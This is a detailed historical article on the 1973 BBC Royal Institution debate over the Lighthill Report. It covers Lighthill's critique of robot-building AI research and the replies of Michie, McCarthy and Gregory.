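# The 1973 BBC debate on the Lighthill Report

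## The report, the programme and the people

The BBC filmed the Lighthill debate, a televised argument about the prospects of artificial intelligence (AI), at the Royal Institution in London in 1973. Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, defended the thesis that gave the programme its title, "The General Purpose Robot is a Mirage". In this debate, a general-purpose robot meant a machine that could replace a person in a wide range of tasks, rather than one built for a single job. Donald Michie, John McCarthy and Richard Gregory, who all worked on machine or human intelligence, spoke against him before an invited audience.

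The dispute began about a year before the debate, when Lighthill wrote a survey of AI in 1972 for the Science Research Council (SRC), then the main British public funder of university science. The survey strongly criticised the part of the field that built robots. The SRC published it in 1973, and it is now known as the Lighthill Report. Michie, who led the country's largest AI group, depended on SRC money.

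### Why the council asked an outsider

Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the SRC needed a general view of the field because it was receiving more and more applications for AI research, from engineers, mathematicians and biologists. The University of Edinburgh made the heaviest demands. In a *Times* article of 1 June 1973, Alan Cane counted 50 staff there and half as many technicians, and noted that the SRC had financed Michie's work since 1963. SIGART (1973), the newsletter of an American society for AI researchers, reprinted the article that August. According to Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, an online edition of the report with a short history, Edinburgh also wanted an American computer, the DEC-10, because most American researchers used one. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that researchers at Sussex were also pressing for expensive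 American hardware, and that the council worried about the cost.

The Edinburgh researchers were also quarrelling among themselves. Michie had become director of the university's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966, and a year later Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins moved from Cambridge to join him. By Bushell's account, the group then fell out over who should do the administration and who should get computer time, so badly that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's people into a separate department.

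Sir Brian Flowers, the SRC's chairman, wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971. The council usually had a group of experts review a field. Flowers explained in his introduction to the published report that he had not thought it possible to find "a dispassionate body of experts" on AI, and so had asked a single outsider for a personal review. His reason is plausible, given the state of Edinburgh. But the historian Jon Agar worked through Lighthill's papers and concluded in *What is science for?* (2020) that the council gave Lighthill a steer before he began. If Agar is right, Lighthill came from outside AI but was not entirely independent of the council's worries about it.

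Lighthill made no secret of how little time he had spent. He described the result as the view of a lay person after two months of reading, letters and conversation, and Agar found the expense claim: 39 whole days at £12.60 a day, or £491.40. The report thanks 51 people by name. All three of the men who would oppose him on television are on the list, as are several leading Americans, among them Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Michie was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty, and that he had not consulted enough experts, especially abroad. The list answers part of that complaint, though a name on a list tells nobody how long Lighthill listened. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, made a narrower point that is easier to check: Lighthill credited a great many authors and almost no specific papers. (He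 did discuss one doctoral thesis at length.)

Lighthill dated his text July 1972 and offered no costed recommendations. Before publication, he or the council removed every specific comment on British research, as he acknowledged in the text. The public argument of 1973 was therefore about AI in general, and the passages most relevant to Edinburgh remained unpublished.

### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A, advanced automation, covers machines that replace people for specific purposes, such as reading printed or typewritten characters. Since the aim is practical, he judged this work as he would any other engineering, by whether it beat the conventional methods industry already had.

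Category C is computer-based study of the brain and nervous system, including psychology. A researcher might simulate a network of nerve cells to test a hypothesis about the cerebellar cortex, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement. The program is worthwhile if its behaviour matches what experimenters observe in animals or people. Lighthill thought that if AI consisted only of A and C, nobody would have reason to fund them together or house them in one department. Advanced automation was closely related to computer science and control engineering, while the nervous-system work was closely related to biology and psychology.

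The argument therefore depended on category B. The letter stands for both "building robots" and the "bridge" that such work was supposed to form between A and C. A typical example is a machine that uses a camera and a mechanical hand to stack coloured blocks on a table. Stacking the blocks had no practical use in itself, but researchers hoped it would yield both general methods for automation and ideas about how people coordinate eye and hand.

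Lighthill used the word "robot" in an unusual sense, to mean an automatic device that mimics some human functions without trying to replace people in any useful activity. McCarthy pointed out that this definition excludes industrial robots. It also includes programs with no body, and Lighthill discussed chess programs under B. McCarthy, reviewing the report, took him to have put them under A, which suggests that the categories were hard to tell apart even for an expert. Under Lighthill's definition, a robot that turned out to be useful in a factory would count as automation, and one that explained something about the brain would count as category C. Lighthill himself expected the more successful robots to be absorbed into other categories in this way, so B was always likely to be left with the less successful ones.

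Lighthill judged that work in categories A and C had made respectable progress, though much less than its practitioners had hoped for. He thought category B had failed, and wrote that the attempt to construct a "true Bridge" "is not succeeding". He singled out the combinatorial explosion as the general cause of these disappointments, meaning the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must examine as a problem gets larger. He expected AI to split over the next 25 years, with A drawing closer to its industries and C to psychology and neurobiology, while B lost first its prestige and then its funding.

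In a mid-1960s report on British computing for the SRC, Michie had pictured the field as a dumbbell, with computer science and automation at one end, research on the nervous system at the other, and a "bridge" marked with a question mark between them. Agar finds this picture so similar to Lighthill's map that he thinks Lighthill must have taken his, directly or indirectly, from Michie, one of his opponents in the debate.

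One passage in the report added a good deal to the ill feeling. Lighthill suggested that men who do creative work are making up for their inability to bear children, and that the builder of a robot stands in a "pseudomaternal" relation to it. He hedged this heavily and allowed that he might be quite wrong, but Cane repeated it in *The Times* anyway. Allen Hammond, covering the dispute for *Science*, described AI researchers as "understandably irked".

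The SRC published the report, followed by four comments, in *Artificial intelligence*, a "paper symposium" (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) that the Computer History Museum's catalogue dates to April of that year. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill, and so did Longuet-Higgins, who objected only that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than about its software. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland and Michie disagreed. Sutherland defended AI's contribution to psychology, and Michie defended the Edinburgh work and asked for better computers.

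### "Controversy"

The BBC and the Royal Institution made "Controversy" from 1971 to 1975. Rupert Cole, a Science Museum curator who has studied the series, counts 29 programmes of between 50 and 90 minutes, on subjects from nuclear power to racial differences in IQ tests. A speaker usually put forward a contentious thesis in the Royal Institution's lecture theatre, a panel of opponents attacked it, and then the audience joined in. Cole says there were usually four to six opponents, but Lighthill faced three.

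Cole argues that television viewers were not used to watching scientists contradict each other face to face, and even less used to watching an audience question them. When Robin Fox and Lionel Tiger argued on the programme in August 1972 that evolved instincts govern the social roles of men and women, a women's liberation group dominated the questions, heckled the speakers and walked out during their closing words. The BBC broadcast all this, and the producer defended the decision in print against many complaints.

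The debate's format suited an argument about the Lighthill Report because it put Lighthill in front of people who knew the field far better than he did, which the SRC's procedure had avoided. But it distorted the argument by requiring him to defend a single proposition about robots, when his report had been about whether AI was one field.

### The people on the stage

Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was known for his work on fluids. A paper he published in 1952 founded aeroacoustics, the study of the noise made by moving air. He had also run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aeronautical research centre. In Agar's view, Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays closely tied to practical problems, which helps explain his doubts about category B. Before AI, he had already judged another field from outside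 when he co-wrote a 1966 minority report on Culham, Britain's laboratory for nuclear fusion. According to Cane, some of the American scientists who supported Edinburgh in 1973 believed his advice had lost Britain its early lead in fusion.

Michie had worked with Alan Turing at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park. At Edinburgh he led the only university team in Britain that built robots. He had the most to lose of anyone in the theatre, because the SRC had already failed to renew his main source of support. On 16 May 1973, eleven American researchers wrote to Flowers that the Edinburgh work was technically comparable with the leading projects in the United States.

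McCarthy came from Stanford University. He and Minsky had chosen the name "artificial intelligence", and he had created LISP, the programming language much of the field used. SIGART described him as representing AI in the United States. No British council could cut his budget, which left him freer than Michie to concede faults in the field.

Gregory was a psychologist who studied perception. He had been Michie's colleague at Edinburgh from 1967 and had handled much of the department's routine administration, but he left in 1970 and by 1973 was running the Brain and Perception Laboratory at Bristol. In explaining his departure, Bushell mentions the money he had secured from the Medical Research Council for a laboratory of his own, while Lighthill, in a letter of 1982, blamed the difficulties at Edinburgh. Gregory is unlikely to have joined the debate out of loyalty to the department, and his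 own subject fell in category C, which Lighthill approved of.

Sir George Porter, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, chaired the debate. He was also the director of the Royal Institution, which hosted it in its theatre.

### When it happened, and what survives

Sources disagree about when the BBC recorded the debate. One date given is 9 May 1973. The University of Edinburgh hosts the film and gives the date as June 1973 on its page, BBC's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (1973). Chilton Computing also gives June, but it links to the Edinburgh page and may have copied the date from there.

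The best evidence points to 4 July. SIGART's editor, Steve Coles, gave that date in a note he signed three weeks later, on 26 July 1973, and he had the title, the chairman and the speakers right. McCarthy's *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), a computer file of the points he meant to make, is dated 22 June. That fits a recording in early July or the last days of June, but is hard to reconcile with 9 May unless McCarthy reopened the file after the debate. The Edinburgh page is also unreliable on dates. Its credits say Michie asked for the film to be put online in June 2017, ten years after his death (2007 is presumably meant). None of this is proof, and a BBC production record could still show a different date.

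The date of the broadcast is less certain. Coles, writing nearly four weeks ahead, expected the BBC to show the programme "probably" on 20 August, at a length of about an hour. Whether the BBC kept to this plan is unconfirmed.

The evening survives only in the edited recording and a transcript that appeared online decades later. McCarthy watched the tapes afterwards and judged the editing fair, but the BBC condensed the discussion, so a point missing from the film may still have come up in the theatre. McCarthy's outline fills some of the gap, but only for his own contribution, since it lists what he planned to argue, whether or not he got to it.

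## Lighthill's case against the general-purpose robot

On television, Lighthill attacked the forecast that by 2000 robots would compete with human beings, and even outdo them, over a wide range of activities. According to the billing for the programme, *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, some people had made this forecast in the early days of computers. Lighthill was very pessimistic about using computers, "even the very largest", to give a robot anything like human intelligence. Some scientists were still making similar forecasts in 1972. In the report, Lighthill described letters he received that year from scientists he respected but did not name. They wrote of an all-purpose intelligence with a human-sized stock of knowledge as a possibility for the 1980s, and of machines more intelligent than people by 2000.

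The report used the word "robot" differently. Its closest equivalent to the robot Lighthill argued against on television was the "general-purpose program", which would imitate human problem-solving over a wide field, with or without a body. Lighthill called this the coveted long-term goal of AI and thought it was as remote as ever.

*How to fail and be successful* (Di Tomaso, 2021) describes Lighthill making his case on air from a lectern on a platform above his three seated opponents. He accused AI researchers of oversimplifying very complex problems and of having no answer to the combinatorial explosion once they faced real-world obstacles. He also said that 20 years of work had not had the promised impact in any domain. Di Tomaso is not reliable on every detail (he places Gregory at Edinburgh instead of Bristol), but these charges closely match the report, where Lighthill had already given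 his reasons and examples.

### Automation as ordinary engineering

Lighthill argued against AI by pointing to machines that, by 1973, already did skilled human work without it. A system from the British firm Smith's Aviation landed large aircraft, a complex skill, better than human pilots did. The Air Registration Board had insisted on convincing evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million before certifying the system. Its designers had used classical control engineering, in which instruments measure how far the aircraft has strayed from its intended path and the controls correct the error. Another British company, Image Analysing Computers, sold equipment that used conventional programming to measure metal grains and blood cells in microscope images.

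Lighthill compared category A, advanced automation, with machines like these. Its researchers accepted that conventional methods worked well on particular tasks, but expected their own techniques to apply far more generally. Lighthill thought 25 years of experience had contradicted that expectation, because their programs succeeded only when the designers built in a great deal of detailed knowledge about one problem. He considered such a successful program good engineering for its own task, but no progress towards a general-purpose machine.

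He also thought that AI was losing the competition on particular tasks. Printed characters had proved surprisingly hard for machines to read, and he considered handwritten ones "completely out of reach". Speech programs could handle very small vocabularies, but they could improve by hearing more speakers only if the vocabulary was about as small as the ten decimal digits. Governments had spent enormous sums on machine translation with very little useful result, as the US National Academy of Sciences had concluded in 1966. Lighthill did credit AI with some by-products, especially new programming languages. Some of these had automatic backtracking, which lets a program return to an earlier point and try something else when it reaches a dead end.

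### Small worlds and borrowed knowledge

The robots had disappointed Lighthill most. They needed a large amount of computer time just to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes, even against a fairly plain background. Engineers had found it formidably difficult to coordinate a camera with a mechanical hand, even to the standard an octopus can learn. He wrote that reports from all the world's centres for this work were "disenchanting".

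Many researchers had therefore given up the camera and the hand and were working on reasoning alone. Instead of images of a table, their programs received a list of statements giving each block's position. This removed most of the difficulties of a real table, such as shadows, clutter and objects nobody has thought to describe. Lighthill found many of these programs ingenious but thought they worked "when and only when" the programmer had supplied a substantial amount of human knowledge about the problem.

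His best example of success was Heuristic DENDRAL, a program that helped chemists work out the structure of a molecule from mass spectrometer data. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules up and measures the masses of the pieces. The program listed the structures consistent with the data, starting with the most plausible. It did this relatively well because its designers had studied in great detail how chemical structure affects mass spectra, knowledge that would not help a program play chess or translate Russian.

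Lighthill found the same dependence in programs that solve problems by searching for a path. The programmer represents each state of the problem as a point and each permitted step as a line between two points, and the program looks for a route from the start to the goal. To choose sensibly, the program needs an estimate of how near each point is to the goal. Lighthill observed that people supplied these estimates, and he concluded that most of the intelligence in such programs came from people.

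Lighthill argued that a robot given detailed knowledge of one subject might work, but only on that subject. To be general-purpose, it would need a general method and a large stock of knowledge about everything. It would then have to work out for itself which pieces of knowledge to combine, and Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion would make it fail.

### The combinatorial explosion

In Lighthill's account, the number of ways to group the items in a program's stock of knowledge explodes as that stock grows. If any set of facts might be the one needed to solve a problem, each new fact doubles the number of possible sets. Ten facts give about a thousand sets, and 30 give about a billion.

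Chess illustrates the effect, though the figures below are not Lighthill's. If a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and each player's turn counts as one move, looking two moves ahead means examining 35 × 35, or 1,225, lines of play. Each further move multiplies the total by 35. The last column is for a computer that examines a million lines a second.

| Moves ahead | Lines of play | Time needed |
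|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 87 years |

A computer 1,000 times faster could search slightly less than two moves further in the same time, because two extra moves multiply the work by 1,225. The old computer took 31 minutes to search six moves ahead, and the new one would take about 38 minutes to search eight. Lighthill could therefore be pessimistic about even the largest computers without knowing how large they would become.

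He thought theorem-proving programs had already run into this problem. In the 1950s and early 1960s, logicians' results had given researchers hope that a computer could work mechanically from a set of axioms towards a proof. By 1972, Lighthill reported, the people most involved were saying that the explosion rapidly cancelled out any gain in computer power.

### Chess programs and SHRDLU

Lighthill considered chess a fair test of the grander predictions. A computer calculates far faster than a person, but chess has so many possible positions that speed alone would not necessarily decide the game, and a human player's flexibility and pattern recognition might still win. The work had not been short of money, because the big computer manufacturers wanted a spectacular victory to help sell their machines. After about 25 years, the best programs played like "experienced amateurs", at the level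 of an English county club player, and chess masters beat them easily.

He was just as interested in how the programs reached that level. They looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula, called an evaluation function, that gave different weights to many features of the board. People had worked out the formula from their own experience of chess. Lighthill therefore credited the programmers with the intelligence and the computer with speed, reliability and "biddability", meaning that it did as it was told. (McCarthy thought he had misunderstood where chess programs go wrong, a dispute that belongs with the opponents' replies.)

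The hardest case for Lighthill to explain was SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote for his doctoral thesis at MIT. A user typed ordinary English sentences about blocks on an imaginary table. The program carried out commands to stack the blocks, queried ambiguous or impossible ones, and answered questions about how the table looked now or earlier. Some researchers told Lighthill that they would have shared his gloomy view of AI until this thesis appeared, less than two years before.

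Lighthill found most AI papers "depressingly turgid", but he called Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU a pleasure to read and praised the depth and originality of its analysis of language. He accepted that SHRDLU was a robot in his sense of the word, and that Winograd had succeeded to an extent unheard of among people building machines with eyes and hands.

Winograd's program did not change Lighthill's mind, because he thought it succeeded only in a very small world. He noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just sufficient for a slow conversation about a few blocks. The program used theorem-proving methods to interpret ambiguous sentences, which was practical because there was so little to reason about. In a much wider world, he wrote, the combinatorial explosion would work "violently" against these methods. He decided that Winograd's thesis had contributed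 mainly to psychology, by encouraging researchers to think that people use their knowledge of the world even in the details of understanding a sentence. That judgement is defensible, but it meant that he credited the most impressive achievement of category B, the robot-building work, to category C, the study of the brain.

Lighthill had one further objection, which did not involve computing. He thought that intellectually strong but emotionally weak people achieve little in the world because they cannot see which problems are the right ones to solve. A machine that matched human problem-solving would still lack that ability. But he said he did not need this argument, because category B had already failed by its own standards.

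### The next 25 years

The forecast that A and C would prosper separately while B faded follows from this diagnosis. If detailed knowledge of a subject produces success, researchers should work more closely with the people who have it. Lighthill expected automation specialists to learn from control engineers, who understood the financial and social aspects of automation as well as the technical ones. He pointed to a new £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly, and to computer-aided design, where general research had come first and individual industries had later developed their own specialised systems. He advised researchers in category C to make more use of psychologists' data on people's reaction times and errors.

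Lighthill predicted better chances for work in category A that stayed close to its application, but he did not promise that all of category A would succeed. He also refused to speculate about anything after 2000. His prediction about category B is harder to assess as a forecast, because he was writing for a council that could help make it come true. He acknowledged that the council's decisions could very substantially influence the future of the field in Britain.

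### Why people want to build robots

Lighthill had to explain why so many able people built robots if they were such a poor investment. Part of his answer was that robots had fascinated people for centuries, from the medieval homunculus, an artificial little man, to *Frankenstein* and modern science fiction. He asked how far scientists should feel obliged to satisfy the public's taste for them.

His other suggestion was the "pseudomaternal" one that had annoyed AI researchers. His only evidence for it was that robots operated in something like a child's world, where they played games, did puzzles, built towers of bricks and recognised pictures in drawing-books. He immediately gave the builders' reply, that a technology in its infancy has to begin with childish tasks. The reply is a good one, and the limited computers of the time are enough to explain why researchers chose such tasks. In any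 case, a researcher's motives have no bearing on whether the machine will work.

McCarthy prepared a retort. In his *Outline of Debate Presentation* he noted that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist, a specialist in the motion of fluids, analyse AI. He may not have used the line on the night. But a related exchange did take place in the theatre, as McCarthy (1974) recalled in a letter to the BBC's producer, Dominic Flessati. Lighthill had said that hydrodynamics, his own subject, was also to some extent played out, and McCarthy had replied that he did not identify AI with his own career. The BBC kept the reply and cut the remark that provoked it. McCarthy was sorry, because he thought that scientists who knew more about physics than about AI could have used the remark to judge how pessimistic Lighthill generally was. (He headed the letter January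 1973, months before the debate, but the computer file has the date January 1974.)

### What follows from the mathematics

The mathematics in Lighthill's argument is correct, but it proves less than he needed. It shows that a program cannot solve a large problem of this kind by examining every possibility, and that a faster computer will not help much. Both points would hold whatever AI had achieved by 1972. But a program does not have to examine every possibility. If it could safely ignore all but six of the 35 moves in each chess position, looking eight moves ahead would take about 1.7 million lines, nearly the same as looking four ahead without ignoring anything. The number of lines would still grow exponentially, but the program could look twice as far ahead on the same computer before reaching its limit.

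Lighthill's version of the argument about stocks of knowledge also depends on how many facts a program must consider together. If any set of facts might matter, there are far too many sets to consider, but if the program needs to consider facts only in pairs, a thousand facts give about 500,000 pairs, which is manageable.

The main question is therefore whether a machine can find good rules for what to ignore, in many subjects, without a person writing the rules for each one. Lighthill's use of the word "heuristic" partly obscured this question. He took it to mean that a program stored human knowledge of a problem, so he counted every success of heuristic methods as a setback for AI. McCarthy objected that the word usually means a device for reducing the combinatorial explosion, which AI researchers had known about from the beginning. In McCarthy's sense, a heuristic could come from a person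 or from the machine's own learning. Lighthill inferred that it had to come from a person, because learning programs had so far achieved very little. The inference was reasonable after 25 years of work, but a later learning program could overturn it, though not the arithmetic of the explosion.

Human beings are another problem for a purely mathematical version of the case. A chess master has the same 35 moves to choose from and picks a good one without examining trillions of lines, so the number of possibilities cannot by itself rule out a general problem-solver. Lighthill partly answered this objection when he wrote that the nervous system uses "specialised hardware" very economically, and that software might never reproduce the nervous system's ability to organise itself. But this is a conjecture about biology, which he offered only as a possibility.

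The comparison with automatic landing also relies on past results, and on a favourable case. McCarthy pointed out that the landing system had radio signals to fix its position and a straight runway that others had guaranteed was clear. He thought an aircraft would need AI to find an unprepared dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows and potholes. He admitted AI was far from ready for the even harder problem of driving a car in an uncontrolled environment. The example therefore supports Lighthill's claim that conventional engineering was ahead in 1972, but does not show that it could do everything people wanted from a robot.

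The title of the broadcast also went further than the report, because calling the general-purpose robot a mirage implied that nobody would ever build one. In the report, Lighthill wrote that people who had studied the work generally concluded that highly general systems, able to learn and to handle a large stock of knowledge, should not be expected in the 20th century. The failures he had collected were good evidence against the predictions for the 1980s and fairly good evidence against those for 2000, but much weaker evidence that nobody would ever build such a machine.

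## The replies of Michie, McCarthy and Gregory

Lighthill's three opponents all thought he had misjudged AI, but they approached the debate from different positions. Michie wanted to save his laboratory and its robot. McCarthy was defending a science that he thought Lighthill had overlooked, though he also had many complaints about the people practising it. Gregory came to AI from the study of human vision.

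Michie and McCarthy both set out their views in writing in 1973, which is good evidence of what they believed but weaker evidence of what they got to say in the debate. Di Tomaso thought that their side's defence appeared weak on film, and that only McCarthy maintained that the research was sound and that machine intelligence was achievable in a manageable time. This description of McCarthy is slightly odd, because he declined to name any date in his papers from the period.

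### Michie and Freddy

Michie's robot at Edinburgh was called Freddy. According to *Freddy the Robot*, an unsigned web article, the second version had video cameras for eyes and pincers for hands, and could assemble simple models. Programming and learning took up to two days, and each model took about 16 hours to assemble. The Edinburgh group finished this version in 1973, so Lighthill could not have considered it in his report, which is dated July 1972.

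Michie made more modest claims in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, February 1973). Edinburgh had programs that packed simple objects onto a confined surface, identified a limited set of objects by sight, and stacked rings on pegs. A conventional assembly machine needs parts to arrive in the same position every time. A machine that recognises parts by sight could in principle handle parts that arrive in different positions, and engineers could give it a new job by changing its program.

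Lighthill had visited Edinburgh in 1972. Michie (1990) wrote in *Lighthill 17 years on* that Lighthill asked to see the robot but did not want anyone to run it or explain it to him. Michie blamed Lighthill for the loss of the project, so his account deserves some caution.

Lighthill had remarked that robots lived in something like a child's world. Michie thought people underrate tasks such as moving around a room or handling objects because they are so good at them. A chess amateur can appreciate the depth of a grandmaster's game, but nobody is an amateur at these everyday tasks. Everyone has practised them for most of their waking life and no longer notices what they involve.

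He illustrated this with a problem from his colleague R. J. Popplestone. A robot that cannot see or feel is in a world with two places, "here" and "there", and one or more objects. It can go to either place, let go of whatever it is holding, or, if its hand is empty, pick up a random object from the place where it is. At least one object is "here", and every object "here" is red. The robot has to get a red object to "there".

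The solution is to let go, go "here", pick up and go "there". The robot has to let go first because it may already be holding something, possibly of another colour. To have a program work this out by formal logic, a researcher writes down the facts (nothing can be both "here" and "there") and the effects of each action. The program then has to prove that the four steps end with a red object at "there".

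The researcher also has to write down everything each action leaves unchanged, for example that letting go of one object does not move the others. Michie reported that these extra statements, called frame axioms, made automatic deduction intractable even for this toy problem. The alternative was to simulate the world directly, with a data structure for each situation and a procedure for each action. That worked only while the world was simple enough to describe this way.

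Lighthill could have used this example himself, since a general method had failed on a problem with only two places and three actions. Michie took it to show that the difficulty lay in representing what a robot knows so that it could easily compute what it would know after acting. He pointed to STRIPS, a system at the Stanford Research Institute that combined logic with heuristic search to plan how a robot should push boxes between rooms. It also stored successful plans and reused parts of them.

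### Knowledge as a cure for the explosion

Michie agreed with Lighthill that the combinatorial explosion was important, and called it the "natural enemy" of the AI researcher. But Lighthill had argued that a growing stock of knowledge would cause an explosion, while Michie thought knowledge was the best way to prevent one.

One of his examples was a program that interprets line drawings of flat-sided solids. Each line may show an edge that sticks out, an edge that goes in, or an edge with only one of its two surfaces visible. A drawing of a cube has nine lines, so there are 19,683 combinations. But a researcher named Huffman had shown that, for solids with three surfaces at each corner, lines can meet in only twelve physically possible ways. A program can therefore discard any interpretation that has some other arrangement at a corner or gives one line two meanings.

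DENDRAL, the chemistry program, used knowledge in a similar way. It kept one list of fragments that the molecule must contain and another of fragments that it must not contain. For example, before adding a carbon atom to the end of a particular chain, it checked the mass spectrum for two specific peaks. If they were missing, the program dropped that structure and everything it might have built from it.

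Michie's third example was McCarthy's puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on an 8 × 8 chequerboard when two opposite corners are removed. The task is impossible because each domino covers one black square and one white, while opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A program could try arrangements for a very long time, but anyone who thinks of the colours can see that no further search is needed.

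These examples are a good answer to the claim that more knowledge must make the combinatorial explosion worse. They are a weaker answer to Lighthill's complaint that people supplied the intelligence, because a person had worked out the twelve corners, the chemistry and the trick with the colours. Michie's better evidence on that point was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which learned to play as well as a good county player and far better than Samuel. Michie thought it had helped discredit the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in". But the program played only one game, and Samuel had designed its learning method.

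Lighthill had counted the failure of machine translation against AI, but Michie blamed it on the early projects' assumption that a machine could translate a text without understanding it. He borrowed an example from Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. A reader needs to know a good deal about politics to tell that "they" means the councilmen in the first version and the women in the second. The example explains why the early projects failed, but it also suggests that a successful translator would need a great deal of knowledge, which was a discouraging prospect in 1973.

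To show practical benefits, Michie wrote that NASA scientists had used a program to ask questions in English about Moon rocks, and that DENDRAL outperformed post-doctoral chemists at identifying certain organic compounds. A Stanford robot could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws, using only mechanical feedback. Industrial laboratories in America and Japan were taking up automatic assembly. None of these successes came from Edinburgh, and Lighthill could answer them all by classifying useful machines as automation. Michie thought DENDRAL was also a rich source of general mechanisms, such as forming hypotheses and searching selectively among them.

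### McCarthy's missing subject

McCarthy's main objection was that Lighthill had left out the subject he was supposed to review. In *General Line Concerning Lighthill Report*, notes dated 14 June 1973, he described basic AI research as the study of intellectual mechanisms, apart from how people or animals realise them. He planned to open with this point at the debate. In his *Outline of Debate Presentation*, he also separated the subject from its applications. His examples of mechanisms included searching a tree of possible moves, representing facts about a scene or someone's state of mind, and learning from a teacher.

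Lighthill's scheme has no place for this study, because he thought category B was worthwhile only if it helped A or C. McCarthy complained that Lighthill had not even recognised the idea of a separate subject, let alone refuted it.

In his 1974 review of the report, McCarthy argued that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a person or a machine. Both also have to pick out the relevant part of their experience and divide a problem into parts that they can think about separately. If he was right, researchers could learn what solving a problem requires without studying a brain or building a product. Lighthill's remark about the brain's specialised hardware suggests otherwise, because very different methods might suit very different hardware.

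Chess was McCarthy's best example of an experiment teaching researchers something about a mechanism. Lighthill had written that a chess program's heuristics were in its evaluation function, the formula that scores positions. McCarthy called this a "goof" that Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and Alex Bernstein had also made before Lighthill. The disappointing play of Bernstein's program showed that choosing which moves to examine mattered more than scoring positions. Programs usually lost because they had not examined the right line of play. They did best in the opening, where scoring matters most, and worst in positions where a player needs an idea to know where to look.

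The correction weakens Lighthill's argument less than McCarthy implied. If people also wrote the rules for choosing which lines to examine, the intelligence still came from people. But the correction supports McCarthy's main charge, because several experts had made a reasonable guess about how problem-solving works and an experiment had proved them wrong. In the outline, McCarthy repeated a Soviet computer scientist's remark that chess is the fruit fly of AI, and asked whether Lighthill would recommend doing genetics on elephants.

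He also briefly answered Lighthill's worry that a machine would not know which problems were worth solving. He suggested that humans should perhaps keep choosing the problems for now.

McCarthy thought that Lighthill had misunderstood why programs needed so much help from people. Nobody yet knew a good general way to represent everyday knowledge in a computer, and most researchers expected to need one before machines could acquire much knowledge for themselves. He had long known about the combinatorial explosion, but he admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. He accepted much of Lighthill's evidence but disputed that it showed a dead end rather than an early stage.

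### Twenty-five years, and McCarthy's own complaints

In his outline, McCarthy asked why anyone should say AI had failed after 25 years, when making machines as intelligent as humans might take a long time. He did not know how to set a deadline for programs to play master-level chess, although he had bet £250 that one would beat the chess player David Levy by 1978. By June 1973 he doubted he would win the bet.

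Lighthill had judged the field against its own researchers' forecasts, and McCarthy conceded that some had made bad ones. The inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that wrongly assumed any problem would fit their scheme. But McCarthy never said what would count as failure, which is a serious gap in an argument addressed to a funding body. He came closest to a standard when he said that AI's rate of solid progress was perhaps greater than that of most social sciences and less than that of many physical sciences, but he did not explain how he had compared them.

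McCarthy himself criticized AI for too many experiments that contributed nothing to theory. In his review he called this the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and writes a paper announcing it, often without a coherent account of how the program works. He complained that SIGART's newsletter printed the results of computer chess tournaments as if the programs were human players whose thoughts nobody could inspect. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move and how a later one could avoid the mistake. His outline lists this failing among the public's legitimate complaints about how AI researchers had spent its money. He did not single out British researchers, who he thought were doing well given their weak computers.

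Michie's standard was easier to meet than McCarthy's. He no longer saw a meaningful distinction between a theory of an intelligent function and an algorithm for performing it, together with any useful theorems about the algorithm. On that view, a program that stacks rings is already a large part of a theory of stacking rings. McCarthy would have asked what anyone could learn from the program about other tasks, which was close to what Lighthill wanted to know.

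McCarthy had no complaint about how the BBC treated his side, and he thought the cuts had mostly improved the discussion. He told the producer, Dominic Flessati, that he had originally asked for the tapes so that he could perform better in future. He believed that a scientist with a case to argue and a producer who wants a good show always have somewhat different interests, but he found no example of this in the programme. He mentioned the lost dig at Lighthill's pessimism about hydrodynamics. He also missed a funny scene with some glasses of water, and guessed that the cameras had failed to catch both sides of it.

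### Gregory and seeing machines

Gregory's influence on the robot is clearest in the acknowledgements of a 1971 paper by the Edinburgh group, which Michie later quoted. The group credited Gregory with much of its original motivation, in particular his dictum that "the cheapest store of information about the real world" is the real world itself.

The dictum is relevant to Lighthill's argument about stocks of knowledge. A robot that can look around does not need to store the position of every object in a room, because it can check when it needs to know. Researchers who gave up cameras to work on reasoning also gave up this advantage.

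Looking requires knowledge too, however. The Edinburgh group also credited Gregory with stressing the role of internal models in perception. Many different solid objects can produce the same flat image, so interpreting one requires some knowledge of what objects are like. The line-drawing program, for example, needs rules about corners to interpret nine lines on paper as a cube. A machine that can see therefore needs less knowledge about where particular things are, but still a great deal about what kinds of things there are and how they look. It also cannot see in advance what would happen if it acted. Lighthill could fairly have replied that looking still took a robot a great deal of computation.

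In his June notes, McCarthy gave a reason for building robots instead of studying vision by itself. Earlier researchers had treated vision as sorting patterns into a fixed number of categories. McCarthy thought this did not work at all for driving or handling objects, and that the robot projects had made people see it. For example, a program that correctly labels a picture "cup" does not give a mechanical hand the position of the handle. McCarthy allowed that researchers might have learned this without robots, but said they had not.

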